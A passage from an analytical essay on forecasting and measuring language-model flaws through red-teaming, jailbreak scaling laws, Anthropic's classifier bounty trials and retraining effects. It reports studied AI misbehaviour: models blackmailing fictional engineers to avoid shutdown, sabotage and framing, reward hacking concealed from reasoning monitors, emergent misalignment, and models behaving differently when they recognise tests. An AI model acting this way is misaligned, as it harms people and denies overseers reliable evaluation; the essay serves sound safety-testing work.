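Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the share of requests broken after 10,000 (7,200 for images and sound). The forecasts missed by 4.6 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the models that were eventually broken most often. For two other models, the curve flattened because of the testing procedure rather than the models themselves. The program stopped attempting a request as soon as its automatic grader reported a success. When people later rejected some of those successes, the requests counted as unbroken again, even though the program had stopped attempting them early.

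The power law comes from averaging over requests of unequal difficulty. If one request has a chance p of succeeding at each attempt, the chance that it is still unbroken after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, faster than any power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual requests behave this way.

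Let f(p) be the density of p across requests. The share still unbroken after k attempts is

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

When k is large, only requests with a tiny p are still unbroken, so the shape of f near zero decides the result. Suppose that f(p) is close to Cp^(b−1) there, where C is a constant. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Writing x for kp gives

U(k) ≈ Ck^(−b) ∫ x^(b−1) e^(−x) dx, for x from 0 to infinity

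The integral no longer contains k. It is a fixed number, which mathematicians write as Γ(b), so

U(k) ≈ CΓ(b)k^(−b)

When U is small, −ln S is almost equal to U, which gives the observed law. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k implies a density of this form near zero.

For example, if f(p) is 1/(2√p), b is 0.5, and about 8.9 percent of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and 0.89 percent after 10,000. If instead every request had a p of 0.03, about 5 percent would be unbroken after 100 attempts and practically none after 500.

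This is the same mathematics as for unequal faults, with requests in place of faults and b in place of Littlewood's α. But Hughes and colleagues knew from the start there were 159 requests, whereas a software tester has to estimate the number of faults.

The derivation also explains why attacks on one small model, Llama 3 8B, were an exception and succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every request succeeded within the permitted attempts, so there were no very hard requests to extend the curve. On artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that estimating the distribution of p and then calculating the curve from it cut the error in b roughly tenfold compared with fitting a line to the curve.

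*Escaping Alignment* (2026) makes the power law look less dependable, because it finds that success does not follow one cleanly. Other researchers had reported that the curve turns exponential after enough attempts, which the paper attributes to the small size of the test sets. A list of 159 requests has a hardest one, and the power law has to end once there are enough attempts to break that one too.

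*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) met a different problem when it tried to extrapolate beyond 100 attempts with a smooth distribution of p, the probability that a behaviour appears in a single attempt. Many behaviours had never appeared in those 100 attempts, while others appeared almost every time. No single curve of the chosen type fitted both groups, so the paper added a separate group with a p of exactly zero. The forecast depends largely on that choice, because a behaviour absent from 100 attempts could have a p of 0 and never appear, or a p of 0.01 and almost certainly appear within 1,000.

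### Attackers who learn

The derivation assumes that p is constant. That suits a program that varies its attempts at random, but a person learns from failed attempts. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1 in 10,000 per attempt at first and doubles with every 1,000 attempts. By the 1,000th attempt, the attacker has a 13 percent chance of having succeeded. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate would extrapolate that to 51 percent by the 5,000th attempt, but the true figure would be 99 percent.

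The discovery curve also changes when a stronger attacker takes over. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested many language models as attackers against many others and found that success depended on the gap in ability between attacker and target, generally rising along an S-shaped curve as the attacker's relative ability increased. The curve for one family of models also predicted results for newer, more capable targets that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Researchers may therefore be able to forecast the effect of a stronger attacker if they can measure its ability. They expect human red-teamers to become less effective as models improve, but say that new kinds of attack could change this.

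### Anthropic's classifier trials

Two trials of one defence, constitutional classifiers, show how much can change between campaigns. These classifiers are separate models that screen a language model's inputs and outputs and block harmful exchanges. In both trials, Anthropic asked people to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to every item on a list of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which was by invitation. An Anthropic web page of the same name (2025) gives the results of the second, which was open to the public.

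| | Invited trial | Public trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Duration | two months | seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Participants who got through every question | none | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | 1, and 1 borderline |

The defence lasted five days in public testing before four people got past it on the sixth and seventh days. After the invited trial, a forecaster might reasonably have expected it to survive another few thousand hours.

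The two outcomes don't conflict if only a universal jailbreak counts as a success, which is the strictest standard. There was one such success, and if it had been equally likely in every hour of both trials, it would have had a 44 percent chance of falling in the public one. If success means getting through every question, there were four successes, and under the same assumption the chance that all four would fall in the public trial is only about 4 percent.

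The two groups also attacked different systems. The invited participants attacked a prototype that was too strict to sell, refusing about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. By the time of the public trial, Anthropic had developed a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The questions and rewards had also changed, and an automatic grader gave the public quick feedback. Nobody can separate the effects of these changes from the effect of having new participants.

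The public trial met the four conditions fairly well. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout and counted more than 300,000 chats. Its grader wrongly refused to mark about 1 percent of submissions, and Anthropic calculates that better grading would have changed 0.26 percent of outcomes. But participants had to work through eight levels and could learn on the way. If successes had come at a steady rate, there would have been a less than 1 percent chance of all four successes falling in the last two days. The count of complete successes stayed at zero until the sixth day, but a record of how many people had reached each level would have given a forecaster some warning.

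Even the effort spent in the invited trial is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs and participants' self-reported hours, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. They also found that the most successful of the 113 reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, not in the classifiers. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with four reports succeeding on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest.

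*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four successive designs and includes a count of attempts, which most campaigns lack. A high-risk find is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Finds that answered all eight |
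|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Single improved classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The falling rate may reflect reliability growth, but the counts are small enough that chance could also explain it. If the production version were no better than the previous generation, and the 14 finds were spread at random over the attempts on both, the production version would have had at most one find about 15 percent of the time. The designs also guarded different language models, and the bounty rules and questions changed before the third test.

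Although the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's 569,000 attempts were a fair sample of what its participants could do, but they could not be used to predict what those experts would find.

### Reliability for one user and another

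Ordinary users are another distinct population. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a language model has a separate reliability for each combination of user, task and definition of failure, because the same model fails more often for people who ask it harder things. He cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. If nine-tenths of a user's work resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would fail about 13 percent of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would fail about 41 percent of the time.

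Another study that Zhao cites found that changing only the format of a question could shift one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. An operational profile that lists tasks but not the ways people phrase them would miss this effect.

Zhao notes that an analyst can, in principle, estimate users' failure rate even from tests designed to find faults, by weighting each result by the ratio of how often users supply that input to how often testers did. This is possible when a program draws the test inputs from a known distribution, but with human red-teamers, nobody knows how often either testers or users supply a given input.

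Measuring reliability directly can take few tests if the claim is modest. Zhao's example is a customer-service model that a company will accept only with 95 percent confidence that serious failures affect fewer than 2.5 percent of billing disputes. Testing 119 conversations without a serious failure is enough, provided that the conversations are independent, resemble the company's real disputes and are graded correctly. Zhao offers a research plan, not a tested method, and treats security as a separate question because attackers don't follow the operational profile.

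### Failure rates and kinds of failure

The successful forecasts in this field all predict either the chance that the worst query works or the share of items on a fixed list for which an attack has succeeded. None estimates how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. To estimate that, an analyst would have to sort successful attacks by kind of failure and track how often new kinds appear, for instance with the Good-Turing estimate used in fuzzing.

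*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this reasoning to deployed machine-learning systems, estimating how much of what they encounter is outside their experience. It notes that few people had connected such estimates with the risks of deployment. Like the discovery curves for the 1,000 prompts, these estimates depend on the unit of counting. When *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) sampled items such as grading criteria and grouped them finely, nearly every item formed its own group. The estimated chance that the next item would be new therefore stayed close to 1, with no sign that new items were running out.

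In tests by Hughes and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with about 124 of 159 requests within 10,000 attempts at each. A good extrapolation could predict how many more attempts the other 35 or so would take, but a developer could not use it to work out how many repairs the model needed.

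## How retraining and new capabilities change what there is to find

A developer who repairs a language model usually retrains it, and the retrained model may have different flaws from the one the testers attacked. When a programmer corrects the payroll program's rule for 29 February, she changes a few lines and can list and retest the routines that use them. Her repair may still add a fault, as imperfect-debugging models allow, but she knows where to look first. Retraining adjusts a great many of a model's numerical settings, or *weights*, at once, so examples about one subject can change the answers on another. It can therefore remove a flaw, hide it from testers, or create new flaws in subjects the developer wasn't trying to change.

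For this reason, an analyst can't simply combine the flaws found in successive versions into one curve. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and testers find each one at a rate of 0.01 per hour. After 160 hours they have found 80, and the developer retrains the model, which removes all 80. The table shows what testers would expect after another 160 hours, depending on what else the retraining did. The last column comes from a Goel-Okumoto curve fitted to both periods.

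| Other effect of retraining | Finds in the second period | Undiscovered flaws left | Estimate from the joined curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Creates 40 new flaws | 48 | 12 | 72 |
| Makes the other 20 flaws ten times harder for testers to find | 3 | 17 | 0 |

The joined curve is right only if retraining works like a set of perfect software patches. The third case is the most dangerous, because a developer who sees the number of flaws found drop from 80 to 3 will think the repair went well. The inflow model for constantly changing software doesn't solve the problem, since it assumes that new faults arrive steadily and are as easy to find as the old ones.

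### Repairs that work mainly on the test

In tests published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to correct this behavior in Anthropic's models. They put Claude Sonnet 4 into invented situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average.

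Training the model on about 10,000 examples of resisting temptations very similar to those in the test lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for resisting lowered it to 3 percent, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such repairs risky because they make misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

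Other training did carry over. In one set of examples, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, instead of facing one itself. Three million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of this material lowered the test rate about as far as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on an audit. The quality of the advice mattered. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers left out a final step that rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

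In another experiment, training on stories of well-behaved AIs and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Such improvements lasted through later *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and is trained to favor those that score well.

Any of these repairs would flatten a discovery curve drawn from the blackmail test, whether or not it removed flaws elsewhere. To find out whether it did, a developer needs tests that were not used to design the repair. Kutasov and colleagues think narrow training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak, but they saw blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem.

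### Shortcuts that disappear from the written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

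*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) showing that the 61 percent refers to how often words associated with cheating appeared. Over the same period, features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

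This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation.

Concealment can also arise when nobody penalises suspicious words. In experiments on openly available models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* added a commonly used penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version. The models learned to cheat on their tasks while their written reasoning described honest attempts to solve them.

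In both cases the flaw still affects users, but testers who rely on the reasoning find it less often. In Miller's formula, the flaw's rate has dropped under testing but not in use. Testers who check the finished work instead would avoid this error, though they would need some other way to recognise a shortcut.

### New misbehaviour from narrow training

Training on one subject can also create flaws in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) built on this discovery later that year.

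*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the rates as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training presented the same code as material for a security course. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the person answering, as well as on the code itself.

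Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused the effect. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misbehaviour that training on insecure code had caused.

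After training on one subject, these failures appeared on many subjects together, and a little more training removed them together, whereas a growth model treats faults as independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces this to a pattern of internal activity that the AI model had before fine-tuning. Blocking that pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7 percent to zero. The result could be counted as one new flaw, the shared pattern, or as hundreds of separate failures.

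Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, and milder conditions gave weaker results:

- Wang and colleagues found no broad misbehaviour after a model learned to cheat on real programming tasks, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.
- The experiments on openly available models found cheating consistently, but broad misbehaviour appeared only on some tests.
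- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned models on human-written documents about villains and domination. These did not reliably cause the effect, but artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

More limited spread seems easier to produce. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on cheating that did minor harm raised the rate of cheating that did serious harm from 28 to 78 percent. But all the tasks had a similar structure, so the model did not have to generalise far.

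Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety, which matters more to an ordinary developer. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on just 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose to as much as 85.7 percent, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10 percent. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those that seemed most in conflict with the safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found a loss of safety after fine-tuning on mathematics, the sentiment of sentences, and code. It treats the loss as forgetting and adapts methods designed to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones.

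According to Guo and colleagues, the fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests internally but no longer refused them. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the success rate of harmful requests without changing the weights. Companies that include safety examples in every round of training may therefore avoid much of this damage, but a customer who fine-tunes a model on its own data may not. A repaired flaw in a language model can come back after training on something unrelated, contrary to the assumption in growth models that repairs are permanent.

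### New abilities and stronger testers

A more capable model gives testers more to examine. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training used conversations in which the model had no tools, such as one for sending email. Kutasov and colleagues report that this was enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but not once the models acted through tools. They now think this gap largely explains the blackmail. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training conversations reduced misbehaviour faster, even though the model never needed the tools. Testers who had searched only conversations without tools could have seen the discovery curve flatten without finding the problem.

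Extending the input a model accepts can also expose weaknesses that attackers could not exploit before. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* cites earlier work in which the success of one kind of attack increased, following a power law, as the attacker put more material into the input.

Longer tasks raise the failure rate even if the model becomes no worse at any single step. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, a ten-step task has a 1 percent chance of containing one, and a 1,000-step task has a 63 percent chance. An old failure rate per task still applies only if the tasks stay the same length.

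Greater ability also makes a model harder to attack and a better attacker. The S-shaped curve in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* is based on more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, with up to 25 attempts at each harmful request. The measure of ability is the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If a and t are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, the capability gap is

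δ = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

and, for the median target, the share S of requests that succeed follows

ln(S/(1 − S)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The next table applies this formula to an old model that scores 60 percent and a new one that scores 80 percent, each serving as both attacker and target.

| | Old model as target | New model as target |
|---|---|---|
| Old model as attacker | 31% | 8% |
| New model as attacker | 71% | 31% |

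A company that keeps using the old attacker will see the attack success rate fall from 31 to 8 percent and may conclude that it has removed most of the flaws. If it upgrades the attacker along with the target, the rate stays at 31 percent and the company may conclude that nothing has improved. The old model, which may still be in use, has become far more vulnerable even though it has not changed.

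Human testers are like an attacker that stays the same while the models change. If they find fewer flaws in each new version, the models may have become too capable for them to test well, and people with stronger tools might still find many flaws.

The formula describes four automated methods of attack, and a test of general knowledge is a crude measure of skill at attack or defence. Four early models in Meta's Llama series resisted attacks much better than their test scores predicted, perhaps because of heavier safety training. Later Llama models followed the general trend, so an analyst can't assume that each new version keeps its predecessor's defences.

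### Models that recognise a test

Test results also become less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, points out that recognizing a test can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects the test, or behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real situations of a certain type, recognises half of the tests that imitate them, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers will measure a failure rate of 2.5 percent. If retraining leaves its real behaviour unchanged but enables it to recognise 90 percent of the tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 percent, and the model will appear five times more reliable.

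*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found both openly available and commercial models that recognize when they are being tested. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the test results unreliable.

Counting a model's mentions of testing gives only a rough measure of how often it recognizes a test. In Google's training run, words associated with cheating became rarer while signs of cheating became more common, and mentions of testing could become rarer in the same way. Researchers have also altered a model's internal activity to make it behave more as it would in ordinary use. This provides a partial check that does not depend on what the model writes.

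Later models may learn about published tests in training, just as they may learn about the published Firefox fixes. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training took place before the blackmail test was published. A developer who repeats an old test on a new model can't assume that the model was trained before the test was published, so a lower failure rate may partly reflect the model's familiarity with the test.

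### Starting again with each version

The best way to handle these problems is to treat each version as having a new population of faults. After every retraining, the developer starts a new discovery curve, retests all the faults found earlier, and uses the previous version's results only as a starting estimate, or prior.

Starting afresh, with a curve fitted to the second period alone, deals well with newly created flaws. In the example where retraining creates 40 flaws, the second version has 60 undiscovered flaws when testing resumes. Testers find 48 of them, and the new curve would, apart from chance, correctly estimate that 12 are left. Starting afresh does not solve the problem of hidden flaws, because the three finds in the hidden-flaw example are far too few to show where a curve levels off. The developer would need a different method of testing.

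Retesting old finds takes little work, because a program can run 1,000 old prompts 20 times each, or 20,000 runs in total, unattended. The tests should cover flaws that the developer repaired several versions ago, because unrelated training can bring them back. They should also include prompts that the developer has never used in training, because passing the others may show only that the repair works on those prompts.

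If the developer has kept the old version, she can also try each new find on it. In the same example, 16 of the 48 finds would work on the old version, which means earlier testers missed them. The other 32 would not, so retraining probably created them. If testers have found four-fifths of the new flaws, as they have of the old ones, retraining created about 40 flaws while removing 80. Knowing how many flaws retraining created would help the developer decide whether to change her training methods, and a joined curve can't provide that number.

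Deciding how much weight to give the old results is harder. Suppose the old version failed seriously in 20 of 10,000 realistic conversations, and the new version has not failed in 2,000. Pooling all the data gives an estimate of 1.7 failures per 1,000 conversations. Counting the old data at one-tenth weight, as two failures in 1,000 conversations, gives 0.7. Ignoring the old data gives an estimate of zero, with a 95 percent upper limit of 1.5 per 1,000.

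The developer could choose the weight by checking how closely failure rates matched from one earlier version to the next, but five versions give only four comparisons. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that the prior should also allow for a sudden large rise. A prior for the number of flaws would be even weaker, because the old discovery curve probably estimated that number poorly.

Searching for new flaws takes the most work. In Anthropic's bounty programme, 198,000 attempts on the production version of its classifiers produced one high-risk find. A developer who starts again after every retraining discards much of this evidence, and if a new version arrives every couple of months, each new curve may hardly begin to flatten before the next one replaces it. Keeping a version unchanged for longer would help, but its results also go out of date. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based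 Red-Teaming* concludes that companies should re-evaluate their deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model.
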